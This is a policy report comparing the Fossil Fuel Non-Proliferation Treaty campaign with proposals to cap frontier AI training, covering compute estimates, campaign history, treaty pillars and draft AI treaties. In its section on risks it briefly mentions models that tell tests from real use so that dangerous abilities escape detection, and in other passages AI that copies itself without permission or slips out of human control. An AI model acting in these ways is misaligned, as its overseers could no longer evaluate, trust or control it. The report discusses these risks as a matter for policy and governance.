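# The Fossil Fuel Non-Proliferation Treaty as a model for limiting frontier AI

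## What supply-side limits are and how they might apply to AI

A supply-side limit restricts the production of something harmful, rather than its use or the pollution it causes. A law against growing tobacco without a licence is a supply-side limit, whereas a ban on smoking in restaurants restricts use. The Fossil Fuel Non-Proliferation Treaty Initiative, a campaign of governments and civil society groups that began in 2020, wants a supply-side limit for coal, oil and gas. Its proposed treaty would end new extraction, wind down existing production and pay for the transition to other energy. Governments have not yet negotiated a text. The nuclear weapons treaties of the twentieth century inspired the campaign, as Cunningham (2022) explained in *What Is the Fossil Fuel Non-Proliferation Treaty?* The campaign does not oppose energy use itself. People would still heat homes and run factories,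 but less and less of the energy would come from fossil fuels.

Some people want a comparable limit on AI, which would stop companies from developing more powerful models but let people keep using existing ones. How much these advocates can borrow from the fossil fuel campaign depends on how similar the two supply chains are.

### Where policy acts on fossil fuels

Oil is produced and used in stages. A company explores for oil by surveying the ground and drilling test wells. A government grants it a licence to extract what it finds. The company then develops the field, paying for wells, platforms and pipelines. A refinery turns the crude oil into fuel, and someone burns the fuel in an engine, a boiler or a power station, which releases most of the carbon dioxide.

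Demand-side climate policies aim to reduce fossil fuel consumption. A carbon tax makes emissions more expensive, an emissions trading scheme caps them and lets firms trade permits, and vehicle standards cut the fuel a car needs. Supply-side policies restrict the extraction, transport and processing of fossil fuels. A government can stop exploration, refuse licences, ban new mines or block investment in pipelines and refineries. In an inaugural lecture that described both kinds of policy, Pellegrini (2022) observed that the overwhelming majority of climate policies have targeted consumption.

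Economists had a respectable reason for this preference. A carbon price lets each firm compare the tax with its own cost of cutting emissions, so in theory the cheapest cuts happen first, wherever in the economy they are. A ban on new coal mines chooses one way to cut emissions in advance. Diplomacy reinforced the preference. Van Asselt and Lazarus write in *Policymakers should target coal, oil and gas at source* that burning fossil fuels causes about 60% of global greenhouse gas emissions, yet governments have treated the UN climate convention as an environmental agreement and not an energy one. Energy Monitor pointed out that the 2015 Paris Agreement does not mention fossil fuels. Many governments also rely partly on fossil fuel royalties, so they have little interest in a treaty about production.

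The economist Alfred Marshall wrote in 1890 that asking whether supply or demand governs a price is like asking which blade of a pair of scissors cuts the paper. Scholars of climate policy revived the comparison in 2018 to argue that governments should act on both the supply of fossil fuels and the demand for them. The treaty campaign's director, Michael Poland, told Cunningham that "we need to cut with both arms of the scissors."

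One argument for limiting supply is that production is easier to measure than emissions. Mines and oil fields are large and comparatively few, and their owners already measure output for tax purposes, whereas a carbon price requires inspectors to verify emissions at hundreds or thousands of plants. Other countries can therefore more easily check whether a promise to limit production is being kept.

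Another argument for supply-side limits concerns sunk costs. Suppose a coal mine needs $60 a tonne to cover its construction and running costs, but only $35 to cover its running costs alone. If climate policy later pushes the price down to $40, nobody would build that mine, but an owner who already had it would keep digging. If that owner went bankrupt, the next one would keep digging too, because the running costs would still be $35. A government can avoid this problem by refusing to license the mine in the first place.

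The political argument is weaker. Voters connect coal with dirty air more readily than they connect "carbon" with anything, and they may expect producers to bear the cost of a mining ban but expect to pay a carbon tax themselves. Proponents offered that last claim as a hypothesis that still needed testing, and they did not present supply-side limits as better overall. Michael Lazarus of the Stockholm Environment Institute, who has long studied these policies, described them to Cunningham as a necessary complement to demand-side measures and "not what you lead with." A limit in one country can also prompt more production in another, which economists call leakage.

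### The AI supply chain

AI has its own sequence, from chips to applications. Manufacturers make specialized chips, and operators install them by the tens or hundreds of thousands in data centers. A developer uses those chips to train a model, adjusting billions of numbers, called parameters, until it predicts text and other data well. The trained model is essentially a very large file. Running it to answer a question or do a task is called inference. An application, such as a chatbot or a coding assistant, uses inference to provide a service to users.

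| Fossil fuels | AI | What a limit at this point could be |
|---|---|---|
| Exploration and licence | Chips and data centers | Refusing drilling licences; restricting chip sales or construction |
| Opening a new field | Training a more capable model | Banning new fields; capping or prohibiting training |
| Fuel | Trained model | Capping output; controlling who may hold or publish a model |
| Burning the fuel | Inference | Taxing carbon; monitoring or charging for heavy use |
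| Heating, transport, industry | Applications | Setting efficiency standards; setting rules for AI in hiring or medicine |

The rows match only roughly. Burning a tonne of coal uses it up, but a developer can copy a trained model and run it indefinitely. Existing oil fields wind down partly through depletion, whereas winding down existing AI would require someone to delete files or switch off machines.

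Chips are a bigger complication because the same hardware serves both training and everyday use, whereas a drilling rig extracts oil but cannot power a car. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used about half of its computing capacity in 2025 for research and training, and the other half to run models for around a billion users. Restricting chips or data centers would therefore constrain ordinary users as well as frontier developers, so a limit meant to spare ordinary users has to target training.

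### Training compute and frontier scaling

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. A common rule of thumb estimates it as

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters at work and D the number of tokens, the fragments of text on which the model trains. The six comes from the mechanics. For each token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition as the model makes its prediction, and working out how to correct the parameters costs about twice as much again.

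The Chinese developer DeepSeek reports in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) that its larger model has 1.6 trillion parameters, activates only 49 billion of them for any one token, and was trained on 33 trillion tokens. The rule gives 6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion, or about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, excluding later refinement and experiments during development. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, some fifty times as much. Epoch also finds that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that pace, a fiftyfold increase takes roughly two and a half years.

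Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and frontier scaling means developing models more capable than those. Scaling depends mainly on extra compute, which is also the easiest input to count, but better data and methods matter too. DeepSeek's report puts its model only three to six months behind the leading ones on reasoning, a much smaller lag than the compute figures alone would suggest. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, argues that a ceiling on training compute would not pause AI development, even if it were set below what developers commonly use, because algorithms and data would keep improving. Any compute threshold in an agreement has to account for those improvements.

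### The proposed comparison

New extraction is to energy use as frontier scaling is to ordinary AI use.

Drafts of AI treaties already separate restricting dangerous AI from sharing the benefits of safe AI. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposed to restrict the most powerful systems while distributing the benefits of safe ones around the world. The preamble of a more recent draft, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, commits its parties to seek "to preserve access to the benefits" of AI while avoiding the dangers.

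AI is easier to limit than fossil fuels in one respect. Burning fuel from existing fields does damage, so existing production has to shrink even if new extraction ends. Advocates of an AI treaty worry most about the dangers of models that nobody has trained yet. A halt to training new models could prevent those dangers without taking anything away from present users.

Substitutes are harder to find for frontier AI than for fossil fuels. Electricity from a solar panel runs a refrigerator as well as electricity from coal. But today's models can't replace a future model that could do things they cannot, so people would have to go without those capabilities under a halt.

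### Why limit frontier AI, and why not

People who favor a limit start from the risks that more capable systems might pose. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sorts these into malicious use, malfunctions (including loss of human control) and systemic effects such as disruption of the labor market. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that campaigns against building superintelligence, ranks them by whether humanity could recover. Its draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), holds that people would probably survive AI-assisted cyberattacks or engineered pathogens, but that AI capable of permanently disempowering humanity would plausibly cause extinction. The argument for acting on supply requires more than these risks. It draws on a finding by Bengio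 and colleagues that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous abilities may escape notice before release. If tests on a finished model are unreliable, and the model is a file that a thief can copy and nobody can reliably recall, then the time to stop is before training. The coal-mine argument has the same structure, with sunk costs as the reason to act early.

Opponents object first that a limit would mean giving up benefits. AI already helps in healthcare, science and education, and more capable models would presumably help more. A climate campaigner's essay, *Notes from the other existential risk*, concedes that this makes restraint much harder to argue for than it was with fossil fuels, which were not expected to bring new benefits such as a cure for cancer. The essay also quotes researchers at GovAI, a policy institute, who argue that restricting development becomes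 less feasible as developers multiply and blocks good uses along with bad ones, and who want societies to put more effort into adapting. Bengio and colleagues warn that governments that act too early, on poor evidence, may entrench measures that do not work, though they warn equally about waiting for conclusive data. Scher, Abecassis and Barnett (2026), who support an agreement to limit AI, acknowledge in the published version of the MIRI draft that the political will for it does not yet exist and that new development methods could make it less effective. The objection about lost benefits seems the most serious, since better drafting cannot remove it and only someone who thinks the next models pose a substantial danger would accept the loss.

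### Earlier comparisons with climate governance

For some years, writers on AI have drawn on climate policy, mostly on its institutions. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) lists the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate science for governments, among the precedents used in proposals for international AI bodies. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) draws a lesson from the panel and the climate treaties about scientific advice and rules that governments keep up to date. In *After Paris*, Perlo (2025) compared the international AI summits with the annual UN climate conferences, and Harvard International Review's *Envisioning an AI Paris Agreement* considered what legally binding treaties add. An article in Resources, an environmental economics magazine, went furthest into domestic policy, suggesting that governments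 put AI revenue into permanent funds, as Norway and Alaska have done with oil money, and plan for displaced workers as they should for coal miners.

These comparisons also identify differences. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) attributes the success of the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on ozone-depleting chemicals, to scientific consensus, available substitutes and financial help for poorer countries, and notes that AI moves faster and has more immediate competitive stakes. The sources disagree about the number of actors. *The AI Risk Spectrum* describes more diverse actors in AI than in climate, while *Notes from the other existential risk* contrasts billions of emitters with a handful of frontier labs. The number of frontier labs is the relevant count for a supply-side limit, at least while the frontier remains so expensive to reach.

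The most pessimistic comparison is a blog post, *Why AGI is not like climate change* (2025), which uses game theory to discuss artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most tasks). Two players rank their outcomes from 1, the worst, to 4. Racing while the other holds back scores 4, joint restraint 3, a joint race 2, and holding back alone 1. Racing scores higher whatever the other player does, so both race and end up with 2. In climate policy, the post argues, mounting damage and repeated dealings eventually raise joint restraint to 4 and lower racing alone to 3, so cooperation makes sense for anyone who expects it from others. The post argues that this shift does not happen with AI, because a lead does not run out, rivals cannot easily see each other's progress, and there may be only one round. It acknowledges an exception: if a racer would probably lose control of what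 it builds, racing alone would not score 4 in the first place.

The contrast makes climate politics look better than it is, because it describes countries deciding whether to cut emissions rather than fossil fuel production. Warming doesn't reduce an oil exporter's reserves or harm that exporter in particular, and fossil fuel production kept growing through decades of climate talks. On the supply side, the two problems look more alike than the post suggests.

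The closest published parallel to fossil fuels, AI Impacts' *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community*, concerns people more than treaties. It likens AI safety researchers to environmentalists who work on cleaner coal and safer pipelines, since both accept the product and try to make it less harmful. It calls for an AI counterpart to the advocates of alternative energy. These people would pursue cures for disease or abundant power directly, without assuming that someone must build general AI first. This approach at least partly addresses the problem of substitutes.

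None of these works uses the Fossil Fuel Non-Proliferation Treaty as its model, and searches in late 2026 found no other that does, so the detailed comparison in this report does not follow a published one. However, MIRI's *Summary* of its draft says that the first article follows Article I of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which also gave the fossil fuel campaign its name.

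## Gathering the first supporters: how the fossil fuel treaty campaign grew

The campaign's central demand came from the Pacific. In 2015, a few months before the Paris climate conference, leaders at the Pacific Islands Development Forum issued the Suva Declaration, which called for an international moratorium on expanding fossil fuel extraction, particularly new coal mines. The next year, 14 Pacific island nations discussed a treaty that would ban new coal mining. In August 2017, a group of academics, activists and analysts published the Lofoten Declaration, which went further and called for a managed decline of existing production. It eventually drew support from 744 organizations in 76 countries.

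Peter Newell and Andrew Simms, of the University of Sussex, added the nuclear comparison to these demands in a *Guardian* article in October 2018. They noted that fossil fuels still supplied 81% of the world's energy and that forecasters expected demand to grow. As a precedent, they cited a 1988 conference in Toronto that had ranked the threat of climatic upheaval second only to nuclear war. They expanded the argument in the journal *Climate Policy* in 2020. The comparison is awkward in one respect, because nobody has proposed a fossil fuel treaty with an exception like the one in the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union wrote much of that treaty, which let five states keep their nuclear weapons while promising to negotiate disarmament.

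The initiative began work at Climate Week in New York on 25 September 2020, with the Canadian environmental activist Tzeporah Berman as chair. Newell and Simms joined its steering committee, along with Mark Campanale, who founded the think tank Carbon Tracker, and James Bhagwan, a Pacific church leader. Its funders include the Minderoo Foundation, the philanthropy of the Australian mining magnate Andrew Forrest.

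### Cities, scientists and churches before states

Vancouver endorsed the proposal two weeks after the launch. By the time the first state endorsed it, nearly two years later, more than forty cities and other subnational governments had done so, including Los Angeles, Paris, London and Lima. City councils rarely control oil fields, but the Fossil Fuel Treaty Initiative describes their endorsements as a signal to higher levels of government. It compares them with the nuclear-free cities that helped build support for a ban on nuclear weapons. Its list later grew to 199 subnational governments, although Kenya's 47 counties make up nearly a quarter of them.

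The campaign also drew on experts, who drafted principles for a treaty and assembled research on why production had to fall. By September 2021, more than 2,000 scientists and researchers had endorsed the idea. A hundred Nobel laureates, along with the Dalai Lama, brought attention to the campaign by signing a letter that the initiative released in April 2021, the day before President Biden hosted a climate summit. One signer was Jody Williams, who had coordinated the campaign against landmines. Senior Vatican officials gave their support in July 2022. The World Health Organization and nearly 200 other health bodies followed in September, which let campaigners talk about fossil fuels as a cause of illness as well as of warming. Nine days later, Vanuatu became the first state to back the treaty.

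Although the endorsements came first, they didn't necessarily persuade Vanuatu, whose region had asked for a moratorium seven years earlier. They probably mattered more for the campaign's standing elsewhere, because a proposal from a few small islands is harder to dismiss when the WHO and the mayor of London also back it.

### How states joined

| Date | States joining | Total |
|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | Vanuatu | 1 |
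| November 2022 | Tuvalu | 2 |
| March 2023 | Fiji, Niue, Solomon Islands, Tonga | 6 |
| September 2023 | Antigua and Barbuda, Timor-Leste | 8 |
| December 2023 | Colombia, Nauru, Palau, Samoa | 12 |
| May 2024 | Marshall Islands | 13 |
| September 2024 | Micronesia | 14 |
| December 2024 | The Bahamas, Pakistan | 16 |
| June 2025 | Saint Kitts and Nevis | 17 |
| November 2025 | Cambodia | 18 |
| By 18 November 2026 | Twelve more on the initiative's count, including Ghana, Guatemala, Kenya, Nepal, Panama, and Saint Vincent and the Grenadines | 30 |

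Judging by the Fossil Fuel Treaty Initiative's record of meetings, most of these decisions came during or soon after a meeting hosted by a member state. In March 2023 Vanuatu and Tuvalu invited Pacific ministers to three days of talks in Port Vila, Vanuatu's capital, and four governments joined. The two countries hosted a dialogue in New York that September, and four days later Antigua and Barbuda and Timor-Leste announced their support at a music festival. Common Dreams reported that they were the first members from outside the Pacific islands. Timor-Leste was also the first with a large stake in the fossil fuel industry, since petroleum supplies most of its export revenue, as Truthout's *island nations back fossil fuel treaty at global citizen festival* pointed out.

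The members began to meet on their own in May 2024, when ministers from the 12 states gathered in Antigua and Barbuda the day before a UN conference on small islands. The Marshall Islands joined the group two days later. In June, officials from the members' UN missions worked on technical questions at a retreat outside New York.

The campaign then grew slowly until 2026. Farand (2026), in *Climate's coalition of the willing*, put the number of states at 18 in July. By early November, the Fossil Fuel Treaty Initiative's *COP31* page, written for that month's UN climate talks in Antalya, Turkey, listed the total as more than 25. It reached 30 on 18 November. The initiative had been recruiting through existing groups of states, including the Caribbean Community and the Alliance of Small Island States. The Voice St. Lucia's *Fossil Fuel Treaty Proposal Gains Momentum as Commonwealth Ministers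 Consider Just Transition* (2026) describes a briefing for foreign ministers alongside the Commonwealth summit in Antigua and Barbuda. Ghana, Kenya, and Saint Vincent and the Grenadines all belong to the Commonwealth, though they may have decided before the briefing.

### What joining means

No fossil fuel treaty exists, and the countries that joined the initiative have only joined a discussion about one. Anadolu Agency's *Fosil yakıt kullanımını sonlandırmak için uluslararası girişime katılan ülke sayısı 30'a çıktı* mistakenly reported in November 2026 that 30 countries had signed a treaty. Gillian Cooper, the initiative's political director, told officials in Brasilia in October 2025 that states took on "no legal or financial obligations" at this stage, according to the Fossil Fuel Treaty Initiative's *Participating Nations working towards a Fossil Fuel Treaty meet* (2025).

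The words used to describe participating countries have changed over time, which makes the totals harder to interpret. The early members "endorsed" the proposal. When the Bahamas and Pakistan joined in December 2024, e-mc2.gr's *Pakistan and Bahamas join push for global pact* reported that the Bahamas fully endorsed it while Pakistan formally engaged with the coalition. The initiative now calls all of them the bloc of nations developing a treaty. A government can therefore be one of the 30 without having accepted every part of the proposal.

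Participation also varies among members. Nine of the 17 at the time sent representatives to Brasilia. Cambodia and Ghana attended as observers and later joined, so observing seems to give cautious governments a route to membership.

The Fossil Fuel Treaty Initiative's *Progress* page separates the government-led bloc from a network of civil society groups, cities and scientists, and from an autonomous process for Indigenous peoples. None of them speaks for the others, so a foreign ministry does not have to answer for an activist's speech, and a million individual signatures cannot be mistaken for the consent of states.

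The same page lists five phases, which are building a campaign, assembling a bloc of states, securing a formal mandate to negotiate, negotiating for 12 to 24 months, and monitoring the result. The initiative places itself in the second phase. In June 2025, officials from the member states unanimously supported starting a dedicated negotiating process in 2026, and expected it to begin at the Santa Marta conference that April. By November the bloc was still seeking a mandate and hoped to get one at the next conference, in July 2027. Rajat Jariwal, a lawyer in New Delhi whom Farand interviewed, called the proposal's weight "more moral than operative" for now, which seems right.

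It is unclear whether the 30 countries include Colombia. PBS News reported in *Coalition to move away from fossil fuels presses ahead without Colombia* (2026) that a new Colombian government has withdrawn from the coalition that grew out of the Santa Marta conference. That coalition is separate from the treaty bloc, so leaving it does not remove Colombia from the bloc. Colombia was one of the bloc's 18 members in 2025, but Anadolu named only six of the countries that have joined since, so the total doesn't show whether Colombia is still counted.

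### What the campaign took from the landmine and nuclear bans

For its methods the campaign looked to two later treaties, both of which states negotiated over the objections of major powers.

Six nongovernmental organizations founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in 1992. Its supporters first tried to get a ban through the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which works by consensus, but failed because countries including the United States and Russia opposed it. In October 1996 Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited willing governments to return to Ottawa within 14 months and sign a ban. These governments wrote the text in Oslo under rules that allowed a two-thirds vote, so no single country could block it. American negotiators asked for exceptions, did not get them and stayed out. In December 1997, 122 states signed. Mine survivors lobbied delegates throughout,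 and their injuries made it hard to discuss mines only in terms of military usefulness.

The nuclear weapons ban followed a similar course. Norway, Mexico and Austria hosted conferences in 2013 and 2014 on what nuclear explosions do to people. The speakers included survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki and people from places where governments had tested nuclear weapons. Researchers described how even a limited nuclear war could cause famine far away. The UN General Assembly then opened negotiations in which states could make decisions by vote. In July 2017, 122 states voted for the treaty. Every nuclear-armed state boycotted the talks, and none has joined the treaty.

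The fossil fuel bloc has copied the approach of working as a small group of willing states, using threatened communities as witnesses and planning to write a text without the largest possessors. Alex Rafalowicz, who directs the initiative, told Farand that a new agreement also affects countries outside it, because they feel pressure to match what others do or because the market for the product changes. Landmines offer some support for this, as Farand notes that even the United States and Russia have had to deal with lower global demand for them. But the norm has limits, and Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland left the landmine treaty in 2025 and 2026, citing the threat from Russia, which never joined.

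The market effect depends on who signs. Many of the landmine treaty's parties had owned mines, bought them or lived among them, so their signatures took customers away from manufacturers. The nuclear ban's parties had no nuclear weapons to give up. Fossil fuel campaigners could reproduce the landmine result only if members also agreed to buy less oil, coal and gas, because a country that produces none can promise not to drill and still import as much as before.

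### AI has the letters but not the states

AI campaigners have already done much of what the fossil fuel initiative did in its first two years. In September 2025 the journalist and Nobel peace laureate Maria Ressa presented the Global Call for AI Red Lines during the UN General Assembly's high-level week. More than 200 prominent people and 70 organizations backed it, including former heads of state and ten Nobel laureates. They asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things AI must never do or be used for, with strong enforcement. Possible examples included controlling nuclear weapons, conducting mass surveillance and copying itself without permission. With less than a month of 2026 left, governments have not reached such an agreement.

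A month later, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangers from powerful technologies, released the Statement on Superintelligence. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. The prohibition would last until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and controllably, and strong public support for doing so. More than 100,000 people signed the statement, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists most responsible for modern AI, as well as Steve Bannon, Susan Rice and Prince Harry.

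Neither text is quite equivalent to a ban on new oil fields. Most of the suggested red lines concern particular uses or behaviors, so a developer could respect them and still train a larger model. The superintelligence statement would restrict development, but only of something nobody has built yet. A company could support it and still begin its next training run, arguing that the result would fall short of superintelligence. An earlier letter from the same institute, in March 2023, came closer to a supply-side limit by calling on all laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The laboratories did not pause, although more than 30,000 people signed the letter.

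As of early December 2026, no national government appears to have endorsed a halt to frontier development or a prohibition on superintelligence. The closest proposals with political or religious backing are weaker or narrower. In his message for the 2024 World Day of Peace, Pope Francis called for a binding treaty to regulate the development and use of AI. More than a hundred British parliamentarians have backed a campaign for binding rules on the most powerful systems, but only as individuals. More than 120 states support a treaty on autonomous weapons, which would restrict how AI is used but not the development of general-purpose models.

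AI campaigners have also recruited few cities. Some American local governments have paused data center construction, chiefly over electricity, water and noise. Building the data centers elsewhere could address those concerns, and they don't commit a council to opposing the AI work done inside. City resolutions on frontier AI would take little effort to seek and would give national politicians some evidence of support. But the fossil fuel campaign's record suggests that cities can pass such resolutions for years before a national government acts.

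A campaign to limit frontier AI would have less time to gather supporters. The fossil fuel treaty initiative took two years to win its first state and just over six to reach 30, and it still has no mandate to negotiate. If training compute kept growing fivefold a year, it would increase more than 15,000 times over six years. The landmine campaign's final stage, which took 14 months, is a better pace to aim for, but Canada set that deadline after governments had seen what mines did to people.

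### Who could play Vanuatu's part?

Vanuatu had an unusually good claim to be heard. It had contributed almost nothing to global warming, stood to lose land to rising seas, and had a vote at the UN like any other member state. No country can yet show comparable losses from frontier AI. Existing chatbots and AI-assisted crime have hurt people, but those harms are most directly a reason to regulate products and their use, while the harms a halt is supposed to prevent are mostly in the future.

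States can agree to ban a weapon before it has any victims. In 1995 they prohibited laser weapons designed to blind soldiers permanently, before any army had used them in battle. The Red Cross had gathered medical evidence on what the lasers would do. But the lasers had limited military value, and the major powers could give them up without losing much. Governments do not see frontier AI that way. The nuclear conferences may be a more useful model. Most states that attended had never suffered a nuclear attack, and they argued that other countries' weapons put them at risk without their consent. States that host no frontier developer could make the same argument about AI. Their witnesses would have to be researchers and former laboratory employees, who can describe how systems behave in tests but cannot speak as survivors.

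The Philippines could point to a more concrete loss. Well over a million people there work in call centers and other outsourced services, doing work that AI can increasingly do. Mass layoffs would be visible and easy to attribute to AI. But they would come largely from the use of existing models, so a government that wanted to protect those jobs might sensibly ask for compensation or slower adoption before it asked for a halt to training. Austria has the diplomatic experience, having helped lead the effort to ban nuclear weapons and hosted a large conference on autonomous weapons in 2024, but it has no particular harm of its own to cite.

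Costa Rica looks like the most plausible candidate. It has no army, one of its diplomats presided over the 2017 nuclear ban negotiations, and in 2023 it hosted a meeting at which Latin American and Caribbean states called for a treaty on autonomous weapons. It also suffered a major cyberattack in 2022, when criminals crippled its tax and customs systems with ransomware and the president declared a national emergency. Frontier AI did not cause that attack, so Costa Rica would have to argue that more capable models could help attackers do similar or greater damage.

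## Writing the obligations: three pillars and an AI version

The first government to propose a limit on frontier AI will soon have to tell others what they would be signing. The fossil fuel campaign has already outlined its treaty, which would end the expansion of coal, oil and gas production, phase out existing production fairly, and fund a just transition, meaning help for the workers, communities and countries that now depend on fossil fuels. Campaigners call these the three pillars, which they adapted from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

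### The nuclear bargain

Under the nuclear treaty, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, and they let inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that their nuclear material stays in civilian use. In return they may develop nuclear power with help from states that already have it, and all parties agree to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. Diplomats summarize the deal as non-proliferation, peaceful use and disarmament.

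Non-proliferation has gone better than disarmament. In the 1960s, forecasters expected 25 to 30 nuclear-armed states within twenty years, and today there are nine. But the five nuclear powers recognized by the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty still have more than ten thousand warheads between them, and their promise to negotiate disarmament has no deadline.

In *Towards a Fossil Fuel Treaty*, Peter Newell translated each part of the bargain into energy policy. Non-proliferation becomes a moratorium on new extraction, starting in rich countries. Disarmament becomes a managed decline of existing fields and mines, and peaceful use becomes money and technology for renewable energy. The peaceful-use parallel is loose, because reactors and bombs share a technology while solar panels and coal mines do not. AI is closer to the nuclear case, because chips supplied for everyday AI use could train a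 forbidden model, just as the equipment that enriches uranium for power stations can enrich it further for bombs.

### Ending expansion

*Treaty Options Papers*, a set of six briefings by van Asselt, Derler and colleagues for the initiative, describes the options open to negotiators without recommending any. One choice is scope. A treaty could cover only the extraction of fossil fuels, or also their financing, trade and consumption, and its obligations could apply only to states or also to companies.

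Drafters can also choose between obligations of conduct, such as refusing licences for new oil fields, and obligations of result, such as keeping national output below some level by whatever means the government chooses. Production targets could be absolute, relative to a baseline, or set by each country for itself, as emissions pledges are under the Paris Agreement.

An AI treaty would probably need an obligation of conduct. Developers cannot reliably predict a model's capabilities before training it, so a government could not credibly promise a result such as "no model more capable than today's." It could promise not to conduct any training run above an agreed size, and to stop anyone in its jurisdiction from doing so. The clause would also have to deal with work that crosses borders, such as when a company in one country hires an engineer in a second to operate chips in a third.

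Letting each country choose its own target would work badly for AI. An oil producer that cuts too little still helps somewhat, but if the danger is a single AI model that nobody can control, one country with a generous limit could undo everyone else's restraint.

The AI clause would also have to restrict some research, because better methods would let developers build increasingly capable systems within a fixed compute limit. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the MIRI draft, cites an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability has been falling about threefold a year. A fossil fuel treaty doesn't need to restrict research, because better drilling technology can't produce oil without a licensed well.

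### Phasing out what already exists

Negotiators need a baseline for winding down fossil fuel production. Van Asselt and Newell (2022), in *Pathways to an International Agreement to Leave Fossil Fuels in the Ground*, point out that the baseline could be either existing reserves or current output, and that the choice affects state-owned companies and private investors differently. They also describe a proposed treaty that would copy the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals and set a date for ending coal production.

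AI doesn't need such a schedule, because the main worry is models that nobody has trained yet. For existing models, the question is whether any particular one is dangerous enough to withdraw.

MIRI proposed withdrawing no existing models. Its researchers judged in August 2025 that these models did not obviously seem able to substantially speed up the creation of superintelligence. Models have become far more capable since then, so negotiators could not rely on that judgment now. MIRI acknowledges in its draft that if a model could cause a catastrophe simply by running, a treaty would have to control inference as well as training.

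A developer can easily withdraw a model that runs only on its own servers, and AI companies already retire old models for commercial reasons. Once the developer has published the model's weights, withdrawing it is close to impossible. MIRI counted between 50 and 100 models trained with more compute than its draft would permit in future, many of them openly available, and concluded that governments could not prevent people from using them. Governments could prevent people from extensively retraining these models, because that takes a lot of chips, and the draft sets a separate limit on it.

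A narrow phase-out clause could combine that limit with a duty to shut down a hosted model if inspectors found specified dangers in it. A broader clause would break the promise that ordinary AI use could continue.

### Paying for the transition

*Building a fossil fuel non-proliferation treaty* (Newell, van Asselt and Daley, 2022) listed just transition last among the three pillars, but the Fossil Fuel Treaty Initiative's *Values and Ideals for a Fossil Fuel Treaty* now lists it first. The new order makes political sense. *The Global Just Transition Pillar of the Fossil Fuel Non-Proliferation Treaty*, also from the Initiative, calls this pillar a prerequisite for the other two and reports that many developing countries get more than half of their national budgets from fossil fuel production, with some getting more than 80%. Poor producers would need money, technology and extra time, while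 rich ones, such as many Gulf states, might need only the technology and extra time.

The money could come through a new fund or debt cancellation. Newell and Simms proposed a Global Transition Fund, following the example of the Montreal Protocol. The protocol attracted poorer countries with a fund and put pressure on outsiders by restricting trade with them. Paying countries directly for oil they leave in the ground is harder. In 2007 Ecuador offered not to drill in part of the Yasuní national park if other countries gave it $3.6 billion, about half the expected revenue. It had received about $13 million when it gave up in 2013. Even with willing donors, someone has to estimate the lost revenue and make sure a later government does not drill. Van Asselt and Newell repeat a warning that other countries may see a request for such payments as extortion.

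Compensation would be easier to abuse for AI than for fossil fuels. Geologists can survey an oil field, but a government could announce a frontier laboratory it never planned to build and ask for payment to cancel it. Shared access avoids this problem. States that host no frontier developer could receive cheap access to permitted models, or chips in monitored data centers, based on what their hospitals and schools need.

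Phasing out coal puts miners out of work, while a halt to frontier AI would mainly affect researchers, chipmakers and investors. MIRI estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the research it wants to restrict, and it cites a center founded in 1994 that kept former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful work. Call-center workers and others whose jobs existing models can do would need help too. An AI just transition clause would have to cover both groups, and the second is much larger and more expensive to support.

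### Two draft treaties

MIRI's draft is the most detailed attempt at a treaty text. A Dutch nonprofit, the Existential Risk Observatory, has proposed a milder Conditional AI Safety Treaty, first in *Time* in 2024 and then in a longer paper. Neither treaty would work without the United States and China.

| | MIRI's draft | Conditional AI Safety Treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Main rule | No training above a compute limit; no research towards superintelligence | Strict oversight of development above a compute threshold |
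| Who decides | Executive Council, initially the US and China, each with a veto | International network of AI safety institutes |
| Verification | Chip registers, on-site inspectors, interviews with researchers | Audits of models, information security and company governance |
| What starts a halt | The agreement takes effect | The institutes find the risks unacceptable |
| What ends it | The Council agrees that development has become safe enough | Presumably, a finding that the risks are acceptable again |
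| Ending expansion | Yes | Only after a finding of unacceptable risk |
| Phase-out | Limits retraining but withdraws no models | Missing; the institutes' power is to pause development |
| Just transition | Access to chips and permitted AI, but no transition fund | Largely missing; unemployment and inequality are outside its scope |

In August 2025, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) presented an earlier version of MIRI's proposal, with 16 articles and an international agency modeled on the IAEA in charge. By November, MIRI had put the United States and China in charge instead. A technical body would do the daily work, but either country could veto its decisions, and American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve medium-sized training runs in writing.

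The draft is more equal than the nuclear treaty in that all parties would accept the same limits on training. But its decision-making is much less equal than anything the fossil fuel campaign has in mind. Costa Rica could spend years gathering support for a treaty and still be able to join a discussion only if the Council chose to invite it.

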